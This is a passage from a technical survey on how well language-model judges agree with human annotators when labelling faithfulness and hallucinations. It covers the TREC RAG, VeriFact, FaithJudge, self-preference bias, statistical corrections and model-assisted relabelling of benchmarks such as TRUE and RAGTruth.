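| Sentences judged | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact match with GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Assessors chose "no support" | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4o chose "no support" | 18% | 19% |

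The rise in agreement from 56% to 72% may come from anchoring. An assessor who is unsure between partial and no support may accept the label on the screen, and Thakur and colleagues think people overruled GPT-4o mainly when it was obviously wrong. But the label could also have pointed assessors to evidence they would have missed, and the 14 topics may have been easier. To separate these explanations, researchers could show GPT-4o's labels for a random half of the same sentences and deliberately make some of those labels wrong. Until then, 56% is the better estimate of how often GPT-4o and a person independently choose the same label.

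Agreement on the ranking of systems was much higher. Thakur and colleagues gave a sentence 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and none for no support, and averaged the points for each system. They compared GPT-4o's ranking with the assessors' using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was above 0.79 in both conditions, so the rankings agreed on about nine in ten pairs. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors, but leniency doesn't change a ranking if every system benefits equally, and random mistakes tend to cancel out over the 150 or so sentences per system.

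### A third opinion on the disputed sentences

Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed. To find out which was right, they had another person and another model, Llama 3.1 405B, judge the sentences from scratch.

| Third judge | Topics | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | From scratch | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Person | Verdict shown | 0.27 | 0.07 |
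| Llama 3.1 405B | From scratch | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Verdict shown | 0.46 | −0.06 |

These kappas aren't comparable with ordinary ones because the sample contains only sentences on which the two sides disagreed, so a third judge can match at most one side on each. If the three labels were equally common and the third judge agreed with each side half the time, both kappas would be only 0.25. A kappa of −0.03 therefore doesn't mean that two people agree no better than chance on ordinary sentences.

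On the from-scratch topics, the third person matched GPT-4o on 51% of the disputed sentences and the assessor on 31%. Since 44% of all sentences were in dispute, this person would have matched GPT-4o about 9 points more often than the assessor over the whole set. This is a real advantage for GPT-4o, but it is based on one person's judgments. That person chose "full support" for half of the sentences, while the assessors chose "no support" for 47% and both models chose "partial support" for about half, so some of the disagreement may reflect different habits in using the three grades.

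Some of the assessors' labels were plainly wrong. One assessor chose "no support" for a statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gives both ages. Another, perhaps relying on memory, accepted a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles that the passage didn't support. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, or chose "partial support" merely because the passage was on the same theme.

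Llama's agreement with GPT-4o is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was right than a person's agreement would be, because models can share biases. *L-MARS* (2025), which describes a legal question-answering system, used Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to check whether citations supported 57 claims. Their kappa was 0.68, above the study's threshold of 0.55. When people then checked 65 claims blind, agreement fell below the threshold.

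### Later results

In the 2025 round of TREC, the judge was GPT-OSS 120B, and NIST's assessors labelled answers to 17 long questions. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) again found that the judge and the assessors ranked systems similarly, with the same five at the top. But the judge gave nearly every system a higher score than the assessors did. The difference was 4 points out of 100 for one of the top five and 27 for a lower-ranked system, which rose from 28th place to 16th. The judge's scores separated strong systems from weak ones but were less reliable for those in the middle.

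Similar averages can also hide disagreement about individual responses. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) is a small study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. GPT-5.4 and people rated from 0 to 2 how well the chatbot's answers rested on the retrieved text. Their averages were 1.67 and 1.63, but their weighted kappa was only 0.40. GPT-5.4 would therefore have been adequate for reporting the average score but poor at finding the bad answers.

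Judges do better on labels that people apply consistently. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in AI search, compared GPT-4o mini with the majority vote of three annotators on five kinds of label. Kappa between the model and the majority was 0.79 to 0.88, and alpha among the annotators was at least 0.81. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between its judge and a legal expert on whether citations exist, match their source and apply to the case. We can't infer much from either result about how a judge would handle a sentence like "The repairs added eight beds", on which people also disagree.

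### VeriFact and the clinicians

Chung and colleagues collected accounts of hospital stays, some written by clinicians and some by Llama 3.1 70B, and split each account into sentences and into atomic claims. Three clinicians labelled every statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's records. "Not supported" covers statements that the records contradict or only partly support.

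| Statements | Clinicians' agreement | If at least one chose "not supported" | If at least one chose "not addressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Llama's text | 88.5% | 34.0% | 31.1% |
| Sentences from Llama's text | 84.7% | 31.4% | 30.8% |
| Claims from clinicians' text | 73.3% | 33.2% | 45.7% |
| Sentences from clinicians' text | 66.6% | 32.1% | 50.7% |

Agreement in the last two columns is low partly because Chung and colleagues left out the statements that all three clinicians accepted, where agreement is easiest. A two-to-one split counts as 33% agreement, so figures near that level suggest that most of these statements had a single dissenter. But the selection doesn't fully explain the low figures. If each clinician had independently caught 80% of the unsupported statements and raised no false alarms, agreement in the "not supported" column would have been 68%.

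Agreement on "not addressed" was higher for the clinicians' own text. The clinicians who wrote it had spoken to patients and seen notes that the dataset lacks, so it contains many statements that are clearly missing from the records. For Llama's text, agreement was about equally low on both labels.

The VeriFact program retrieves facts from the records for each statement and asks the same Llama model for a verdict. It also had trouble distinguishing the two negative labels, "not supported" and "not addressed". In one published example, it labelled a history of cardiomyopathy "not supported" because the records didn't mention it, but a statement the records don't mention is by definition "not addressed". Merging the two labels raised the program's agreement with people by 10 to 15 points on the clinicians' text. Benchmarks that need only a faithful-or-not label can avoid this problem.

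Chung and colleagues used the majority vote as the final label. Two more clinicians labelled the 478 statements that remained unsettled, and discussed any disagreements with a third. On Llama's text, the best versions of VeriFact matched the final labels for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of claims. Chung and colleagues compare these figures with the clinicians' 84.7% and 88.5%, and suggest that the program is better than the average clinician at this task.

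That comparison favours VeriFact, because its labels are checked against a cleaned-up answer key, while each clinician's labels are checked against those of another clinician who also makes mistakes. Two people who are each right 92% of the time, and err independently, agree on only 85% of items. If there were just two labels, the clinicians' agreement would imply that each was right about 92% of the time on sentences and 94% on claims. VeriFact would then be about as good as a clinician on sentences and worse on claims. Chung and colleagues also chose the best settings using the same labels, which slightly inflates VeriFact's score. The result is still impressive for a judge that works without supervision, but it doesn't show that VeriFact is better than a clinician.

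### FaithJudge: examples from the same source

An LLM judge may do better when given people's labels for other responses to the same source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, which uses this approach. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so the judge is given nine of them, with the annotators' marked spans, labels and references to the source, and then judges the tenth. With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best judge without examples. FaithJudge detected 322 of the 396 unwanted hallucinations and labelled 176 of the 203 consistent summaries as consistent.

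These figures leave out the disputed summaries. The next table includes them and counts "benign" and "questionable" as unfaithful. It also shows results on RAGTruth, with the same judge throughout.

| Test set | Balanced accuracy without examples | With labelled responses to the same source |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench, all summaries | 65.2% | 77.6% |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| RAGTruth, answers to questions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
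| RAGTruth, business descriptions | 75.1% | 85.1% |

The examples could help by showing the judge where an article is easy to misread, since several models may make the same mistake. They also show how the annotators apply their rules, which may explain the large gain on business descriptions. Without labelled examples, a judge is unlikely to infer that an empty field for outdoor seating means "unknown". But it can also learn the annotators' mistakes from these examples, and the test would count those as correct.

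FaithJudge suits a leaderboard that keeps the same articles and adds new models, because it needs several human-labelled summaries of each article. Examples from other articles don't seem to be a substitute. In the TRIVIA+ experiments, a judge became slightly less accurate when given three labelled examples, which can't have covered most of the test documents. Even on the old articles, accuracy may fall if newer models make errors that none of the labelled summaries contain.

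FaithBench covers ten models, which form 45 pairs. When all types of hallucination counted, FaithJudge ordered 6 of these pairs differently from the human labels, and Vectara's detector, HHEM, ordered 16 differently.

### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge may give its own responses high scores because it is biased or because they are good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two by using human scores as a measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then rated all the answers, and three trained people rated each answer too. The researchers fitted an equation that, in simplified form, is

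judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *γ* + *λ*

where *γ* applies only if the judge wrote the answer and *λ* only if another model from its family did. The terms *a* and *b* allow for judges that are more lenient than people or less sensitive to quality. For example, if *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 from the model that wrote it and 0.4 from the same judge if an unrelated model wrote it.

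GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families. The effect was small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference between those two models' scores was also small. Mistral Large favoured its own answers more on faithfulness than on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down on faithfulness.

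The human scores were not very reliable, with an average alpha of 0.28. If they miss some real differences in quality, the equation can count those differences as bias. The results held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with ratings from unrelated models, although those models could all miss the same differences.

Self-preference doesn't always affect a ranking. The FaithJudge researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini-high each judge both models' answers to 511 requests. Gemini labelled 31 of its own answers and 29 of o3-mini-high's as hallucinated, while o3-mini-high labelled 64 of its own and 52 of Gemini's. Each judge therefore ranked the other model first, and the difference in strictness between the judges was much larger than any favouritism. Using judges from several companies, as FACTS does, reduces the risk of favouritism, and with enough human scores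 researchers can estimate the bias and subtract it.

### Tests for replacing an annotator

Even a good annotator doesn't match the majority every time, so a judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without a human figure beside it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose asking whether the judge represents a group of annotators as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

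1. Leave out one annotator, and measure how often the judge and that annotator each match the others on every item.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a small allowance, *ε*, for the cost of hiring people.
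4. Repeat for each annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

A useless judge can pass the basic version of the test when hallucinations are rare. Suppose that 3% of responses are unfaithful and that three annotators each miss 20% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the faithful ones. A judge that labels every response faithful does better than a given annotator when that annotator alone flags a response, which happens 4.5% of the time, and worse only when all three flag it, which happens 1.5% of the time. With a small allowance for cost and enough items, this judge would pass. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for unbalanced labels, and a faithfulness benchmark should use it.

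A newer test avoids this problem by using chance-corrected agreement. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) draw random samples of items with three human labels each, replace one of the three with the judge's label, and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. If alpha was *R* with people alone, the judge may lower it by up to 0.1 × (1 − *R*). The judge passes if the drop stays within this limit in at least about 95% of the samples. In the example above, the useless judge would lower alpha from 0.24 to 0.11, which exceeds the limit of 0.08. The test also works when different people label different items, as is common in crowdsourcing.

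Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets, few of which concern faithfulness. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of up to five prompts. The second figure is somewhat generous, since a borderline judge is more likely to pass by luck when given five attempts. Every judge passed on one dataset, and none passed on several others. On SummEval, replacing one human annotator with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65, while using GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54.

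One image dataset had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. In simulations, however, a judge that guesses could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so the researchers recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. No test based on human labels can detect an error that the people and the judge both make.

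When a question has several acceptable ratings, a judge can pass the test by hiding disagreement among annotators. If most annotators accept "It closed during the COVID-19 pandemic" and a minority follow the strict rule, a judge that always gives the majority's label will raise agreement and pass. Omar and colleagues offer two variants of the test for such questions. One runs the test separately within each known group of annotators. The other fails a judge that makes the labels either too consistent or too inconsistent, and would suit a benchmark that publishes vote shares.

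### Correcting for a judge's known errors

A judge that can't replace people on single responses may still be useful for estimating a hallucination rate, if its error rates are known. Let *θ* be the true share of unfaithful responses. The judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of unfaithful responses that it flags, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of faithful responses that it passes. It also wrongly flags the remaining 1 − *q*₀ of the faithful ones, so the total share it flags is

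*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

Suppose that sensitivity is 70% and specificity 95%:

| True rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 8.9% |
| 3% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 7.0% |

One model hallucinates twice as often as the other, but their reported rates differ by only about a quarter. Most of the flags are false alarms, and these are almost equally common for both models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to recover the true rate. Collecting the terms in *θ* gives *p* = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)*θ* + (1 − *q*₀), and therefore

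*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For the first model, this is (0.089 − 0.05)/0.65, or 6%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, along with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates.

The formula requires a judge that flags unfaithful responses more often than faithful ones (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). If the judge does only slightly better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero, and the estimate becomes unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

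When hallucinations are rare, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the second model's reported rate is 7.0% and the judge's specificity is 94% instead of 95%, the corrected rate falls from about 3% to 1.5%. At 96%, it rises to 4.5%. To estimate a specificity of 95% to within one point, researchers would need human labels on about 1,800 faithful responses. Calibration sets are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often points in scientific reviews were similar. Its judge, GPT-5.4, was calibrated on 164 labelled pairs and applied to 65,704. It correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The study's confidence intervals include the uncertainty in both figures.

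That study also acknowledges that the correction assumes constant error rates. On a leaderboard, the judge must therefore be equally accurate on every model's responses. Suppose the second model's style leads the judge to wrongly flag more of its faithful responses, lowering specificity to 93%. The judge would flag 8.9% of the model's responses, and the formula, still using 95%, would give a corrected rate of 6%. The second model would appear no better than the other, despite having half the hallucinations. A judge that favours models from its own family could distort the correction in the same way.

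### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Researchers can avoid this assumption by having people label a random sample of each model's responses. Prediction-powered inference, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines, uses the sample to correct the judge's result on the full set:

estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the sample)

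Suppose the judge flags 8.9% of 10,000 responses. People label 500 of them and find that 6.4% are unfaithful, while the judge flags 9.4% of the same 500. The sample seems to have a slightly higher share of unfaithful responses than the full set, so the estimate should be below 6.4%. It is 5.9% with a weight *λ* of 1, and stays at 6.4% with a weight of 0, which ignores the judge.

The judge's mistakes don't bias the result, because on average they affect its rate in the sample and in the full set equally. But they limit how much the judge can help. With the judge above and a true rate of 6%, the 500 human labels alone have a margin of error of about 2.1 points. With a weight of 1, the margin grows to 2.3 points, so ignoring the judge would be better. The best weight is about 0.43, which reduces the margin to 1.8 points. The 10,000 automatic labels then reduce the margin about as much as 200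 extra human labels would, and a more accurate judge would replace more.

Both corrections treat the human labels as correct. If the annotators miss 20% of unfaithful responses and wrongly flag 5% of faithful ones, they will report 9.5% of responses as unfaithful when the true rate is 6%. Correcting the judge with their labels would move its estimate from 8.9% to 9.5%, further from the true rate.

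## Correcting published labels, and how rankings change

Since 2024, several teams have used language models to flag possible mistakes in published faithfulness labels, and people then decide which of the flagged labels were wrong. One team corrected 7% of the labels it covered, while another changed the annotations on 58% of its responses. Detectors built on language models usually scored higher against the revised labels. Some of that gain is real, but the method also favours the models that did the flagging, because people rarely recheck labels that those models didn't flag.

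### What wrong labels do to a detector's score

The formula for TRIVIA+'s random label flips works for any share of wrong labels. If a detector is right about a share *a* of responses, a share *e* of the labels are wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, its measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 7% of the labels are wrong, a detector that is 95% accurate scores 88.7%. The gaps between detectors narrow, but the detectors stay in the same order, except by chance in a small test set.

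Doctors face a similar problem when they test a new diagnostic method against experts' readings. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports that unreliable readings make the method's measured sensitivity and specificity too low, by an amount that depends on how common the condition is and on the kappa for the readings.

Rankings can change when detectors and labels are wrong about the same responses. If *o* is the share of responses on which both are wrong, measured accuracy is *a* − *e* + 2*o*. For a detector that is 95% accurate, with 7% of the labels wrong, this gives:

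| How many of the detector's mistakes fall on wrong labels | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.0% |
| As many as chance would produce | 88.7% |
| Half | 93.0% |
| All | 98.0% |

A detector's score is too high whenever the detector is wrong about more than half of the mislabelled responses. A detector that is 90% accurate but repeats every mistake in the labels would score 97%, well above the score of a 95% accurate detector whose mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels. This could happen if the weaker detector had been trained on labels from the same annotators. Some overlap also occurs without such training, as in the TRIVIA+ experiment, where real annotators' mistakes lowered scores less than random ones did.

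### Label errors in TRUE

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) checked 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE, the collection that converts older labels to "consistent" or "inconsistent". The four were the BBC summaries, BEGIN's chatbot responses, VitaminC (claims to check against Wikipedia) and PAWS (pairs of sentences that may or may not be paraphrases).

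The researchers had GPT-4 and PaLM 2 label every example using four differently worded prompts, and averaged the models' probabilities. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed examples without seeing the original label or the models' answer.

| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the authors overturned |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| BBC summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% |
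| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% |

These percentages come to 182 disputes and 84 overturned labels, or slightly less than half. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, over two thirds of the disputed labels were overturned. In one such case, originally labeled "inconsistent", the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the chatbot says "She is the nominee in 2016".

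Before discussion, the two authors agreed on 76% of the examples they reviewed, and afterwards they agreed on 93%. Of the labels that changed during discussion, 69% went from consistent to inconsistent, because one author had noticed an error that the other had missed.

Nahum and colleagues then compared nine detectors on the old and new labels. They ranked them by ROC AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faithful response a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Six of the nine show the pattern:

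| Detector | Original labels | Corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained first on inference data | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1st to 2nd |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2nd to 8th |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3rd to 1st |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | 4th, unchanged |
| PaLM 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6th to 3rd |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.86 | 7th to 6th |

The review covered only examples where GPT-4 and PaLM 2 both gave an answer different from the published label, so every overturned label raised both models' scores. But GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were not used to choose the examples, gained about as much. The gain is therefore not limited to the two models used to choose the examples, although other language models may well share some of their mistakes.

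Nahum and colleagues trained the two DeBERTa detectors, both small models, on other examples from the same four datasets, with the original labels. DeBERTa-v3 classified about 36% of responses as consistent, both where the original label was right and where it was wrong. But 58% of the mislabelled responses were actually consistent. The detector seems to have learned how often the original annotators used each label, which helped its score only when it was measured against those labels.

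Nahum and colleagues also improved the small detectors by up to 4% by flipping the training labels that the language models disagreed with at high confidence. Flipping the same number at random didn't help. But the test labels had also been reviewed where the same models disagreed with them, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

Crowd workers would not have been reliable enough for the review. Nahum and colleagues hired MTurk workers to label 400 of the examples and rejected almost half of their submissions. Agreement among the remaining labels had a kappa of 0.07, and the majority votes matched both the old and the corrected labels little better than random guesses would have.

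### ClearFacts and GrayFacts

With only two labels, a reviewer has to call a disputable sentence either correct or mislabelled. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, added a third outcome. They collected 1,749 statements with source documents from 14 datasets, including RAGTruth, two parts of TofuEval and two parts of AggreFact, with roughly equal numbers labelled supported and unsupported. They checked the labels in four steps:

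1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) gave a verdict and reasons for every statement. At least one of them disputed the label for 40% of the statements.
2. GPT-4o mini, with three separate prompts, judged whether the disputing model's reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. Only disputes that passed all three checks went to people, which left 344.
3. Two annotators from a group of five of the paper's authors read the model's reasoning for each statement. They recorded whether it was correct and whether any point was debatable.
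4. If both accepted the reasoning and found nothing debatable, the label was wrong. If both rejected it and found nothing debatable, the model was wrong. Everything else counted as ambiguous.

The annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 statements. They rechecked disagreements that might have been slips and revised many of their answers. In the end, they found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous statements and 68 model errors. Nearly half of the model errors came from missing a detail in the statement.

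The ambiguous statements form a separate set called GrayFacts. Seo and colleagues sorted them by the main cause of the ambiguity:

| Type | Share | What makes the label disputable |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The source is incomplete or indirect, as when the statement gives a person's full name and the source doesn't |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has several meanings, or is vague |
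| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader needs a fact from outside the source, such as that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The verdict depends on rounding, as with 1000.3 and 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

One statement fits two of these types. It calls a football club the "Red Devils", while the news article calls it "United", so a reader has to know Manchester United's nickname to connect the two. This case resembles the green jacket in the article about Jack Nicklaus, and VeriGray would probably label the statement Out-Dependent.

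ClearFacts contains the other 1,590 statements, with the 117 labels corrected. Seo and colleagues ranked nine detectors on it, leaving out the four models that had disputed labels. They scored each detector by macro-F1:

| Detector | Before revision | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
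| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained on R1's reasoning | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on R1's reasoning | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, the only specialized detector of the nine, fell from second place to fifth. The ranks exaggerate the change, because MiniCheck had been only 0.7 points ahead of o1 and is now within a point of fourth place. With about 1,600 statements, each score has a margin of error of about two points. The change relative to o1 is larger, because MiniCheck is now 4.2 points behind it.

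The published scores give a rough breakdown of that change if macro-F1 is treated as accuracy. Removing the ambiguous statements would by itself have put o1 about 1.3 points ahead of MiniCheck, and correcting the 117 labels added about 3 more. By the same estimate, o1 agreed with about 109 of the corrected labels and MiniCheck with about 87.

Surprisingly, o1 scores far below chance on GrayFacts, and below Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 13.5. Seo and colleagues suggest that the original datasets had different conventions for ambiguous cases, but selection is a simpler explanation. Every statement is in GrayFacts because at least one strong general model's verdict differed from its label, so another strong general model's verdict will probably differ too. MiniCheck probably scores highest on this set because it behaves least like the models used to select it. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the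 same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts, which is better evidence than the low scores that GrayFacts statements are hard to label.

The same selection may have contributed to MiniCheck's fall. o1 comes from the same company as two of the four models that raised disputes. If the four failed to dispute a wrong label, o1 would probably agree with that label too and be scored as correct.

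Seo and colleagues warn against applying their figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the original datasets, because they had already used a model to remove statements that made no sense on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". The model removed about 42% of the statements overall, and 85 out of 100 in a test on RAGTruth.

### QAGS and SummEval

Atasoy and colleagues compared the labels in two sets of news summaries, QAGS and SummEval, with the judgments of two newer models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At least one model disagreed with the label on 41 of the 235 QAGS summaries and on 242 of the 1,600 in SummEval. Two of the paper's authors adjudicated all 41 disputes in QAGS but only the first 100 in SummEval.

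Unlike Nahum and colleagues, the adjudicators could see the original label, both models' reasons and the words each model marked as hallucinated. They used their own definitions of hallucination and worked separately at first, agreeing on 88% of the QAGS cases and 83% of the SummEval cases.

They decided against the original label in 22 of the 41 QAGS cases and 78 of the 100 SummEval cases. When both models opposed the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases for QAGS and 87% for SummEval. Their decisions depended heavily on what a model had said about the summary:

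| The model's objection | Accepted in QAGS | Accepted in SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| The label is "faithful", but there is a hallucination | 16 of 17 | 56 of 61 |
| The label is "unfaithful", but there is no hallucination | 6 of 24 | 22 of 39 |

This pattern may be correct, since people overlook errors more easily than they invent them. TRUE's rule also meant that at least one expert had seen a problem with every SummEval summary labelled unfaithful. But when a model reports a hallucination, it identifies a phrase and explains what is wrong with it, and it gives no comparable evidence when it finds no hallucination. The adjudicators may have accepted some objections because the explanations were persuasive. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have influenced the decisions.

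The tie-break gave the models another advantage. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a vote decided the outcome, counting the adjudicators' judgments, the two models' judgments and the original label. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so the original label was always overturned when both models disagreed with it.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, QAGS | 86.0% | 90.2% |
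| Gemini 2.5 Flash, QAGS | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, SummEval | 88.7% | about 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SummEval | 86.9% | about 90.7% |

The SummEval results are estimates because Atasoy and colleagues assumed that the 142 disputes nobody reviewed would have gone the same way as the first 100, which were not a random sample. The published accuracies are also inconsistent with that assumption. Applying the adjudicators' decisions to the 142 unreviewed disputes, separately for those raised by one model and by both, gives about 94% for GPT-5 Mini and 97% for Gemini. That would reverse the order of the two models on SummEval, so the published ranking is not reliable.

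### The revision of RAGTruth

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG*, rechecked the labels of 2,675 responses, nearly all of RAGTruth's test set. A language model reviewed each response and flagged those where its label differed from the original annotation. Two of the paper's authors then independently reviewed the flagged responses, discussed any disagreements, and made the final decisions on the disputed labels.

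The revision changed 1,546 responses. Of these, 676 had originally had no marked hallucination at all. By Yu and colleagues' count, there are now 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as before, which would raise their share of the test set from about 35% to about 59%. The reviewers added 3,540 hallucinated spans:

| Type of error | Added spans | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 (39%) | Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria | Turkey is "a common route to Syria" |
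| Number or logic | 900 (25%) | 100 people fell ill: 95 passengers and 5 crew | 100 passengers and 5 crew fell ill |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 (18%) | A fraternity would have to establish damages | It cannot demonstrate financial harm |
| Prior knowledge | 286 (8%) | The plaintiff is "Joe Doe" | The plaintiff is "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 (10%) | | |

The passenger count is plainly wrong, and the original annotators must have missed it. The sentence about Turkey is more like the disputable inferences in the clinic example, because many readers would expect the easiest way into a country to be a common one. Generalizations and inferences make up more than half of the added spans, so some of the revision may reflect a stricter standard rather than mistakes in applying the old one.

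The paper gives 1,546 as both the number of responses the model flagged and the number whose final annotation differed from the original. If both figures are right, the reviewers never upheld the original annotation. In the other projects, people rejected many of the models' objections, including more than half in the only project that hid the models' answers. Either one of the paper's figures is imprecise, or its reviewers deferred to the model far more than reviewers did elsewhere. It is unclear from the description of the review whether they could see the model's verdict.

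An independent revision, RAGTruth++, also found many unmarked errors. Two annotators reviewed 408 of the test responses and increased the number of spans marked as errors from 86 to 865.

The two revisions don't always rank detectors in the same order. Yu and colleagues ran their own detector with two language models as the judge. GPT-4o mini did better on their revised labels, with an F1 score of 0.845 against 0.795 for GLM-4.7. On RAGTruth++, GLM-4.7 did better, with 0.887 against 0.776. RAGTruth++ leaves out the business descriptions, which may explain some of the difference. GLM-4.7 caught at least 98% of the hallucinated responses in both sets but raised more false alarms on the set with the business descriptions.

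### Missed errors or overstrict judges?

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) used three models to check 176 RAGTruth responses that the original annotators had labelled free of hallucinations. Qwen 2.5 32B flagged hallucinations in 74.4% of them, Llama 3.1 70B in 78.4% and Gemma 2 27B in 97.7%.

These percentages apply only to clean responses that a detector had flagged. The three judges saw those 176, about a tenth of all the clean responses. The detector hadn't flagged the other 1,581. If Yu and colleagues are right that about 39% of all the clean responses contain an error, a rate of 75% among the flagged ones would be plausible.

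Other results suggest that the judges were too strict. Mulakkayala and colleagues also ran the judges on 916 flagged responses, trimmed to the claims that Qwen had rated more likely supported than not. When judging whole responses, Qwen still flagged hallucinations in about 54% of the trimmed versions, Llama in 65% and Gemma in about 95%. Gemma rejects nearly every response, so its verdict provides almost no information about any one of them. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.48.

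*LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to responses from three more models, which it labelled using Qwen 2.5 32B. In a sample that was checked, Qwen's errors were mostly flags on supported text, especially in business descriptions and answers to questions, and clear misses were rare. This also suggests that judges are strict, but the prompt differed from Mulakkayala and colleagues', and the check covered responses from different models.

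Both explanations are probably partly right. RAGTruth's annotators missed some errors, and the judges also reject text that most readers would accept. Mulakkayala and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their own data which explanation accounts for the disagreement. Settling the question would require people to label a random sample of the clean responses without knowing how the judges or the original annotators had labeled them.

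### Why model-led corrections favour models

In all these projects, a wrong label survives if a model and the annotators make the same mistake, because there is no dispute to resolve. Medical researchers call this method discrepant resolution. When a new test and an existing one give different results for a patient, a third test decides. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, describe it as the traditional solution when the existing test is imperfect. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that experts generally advise against it because its estimates are biased. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 guidance, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, gives it special attention in a discussion of inappropriate practices.

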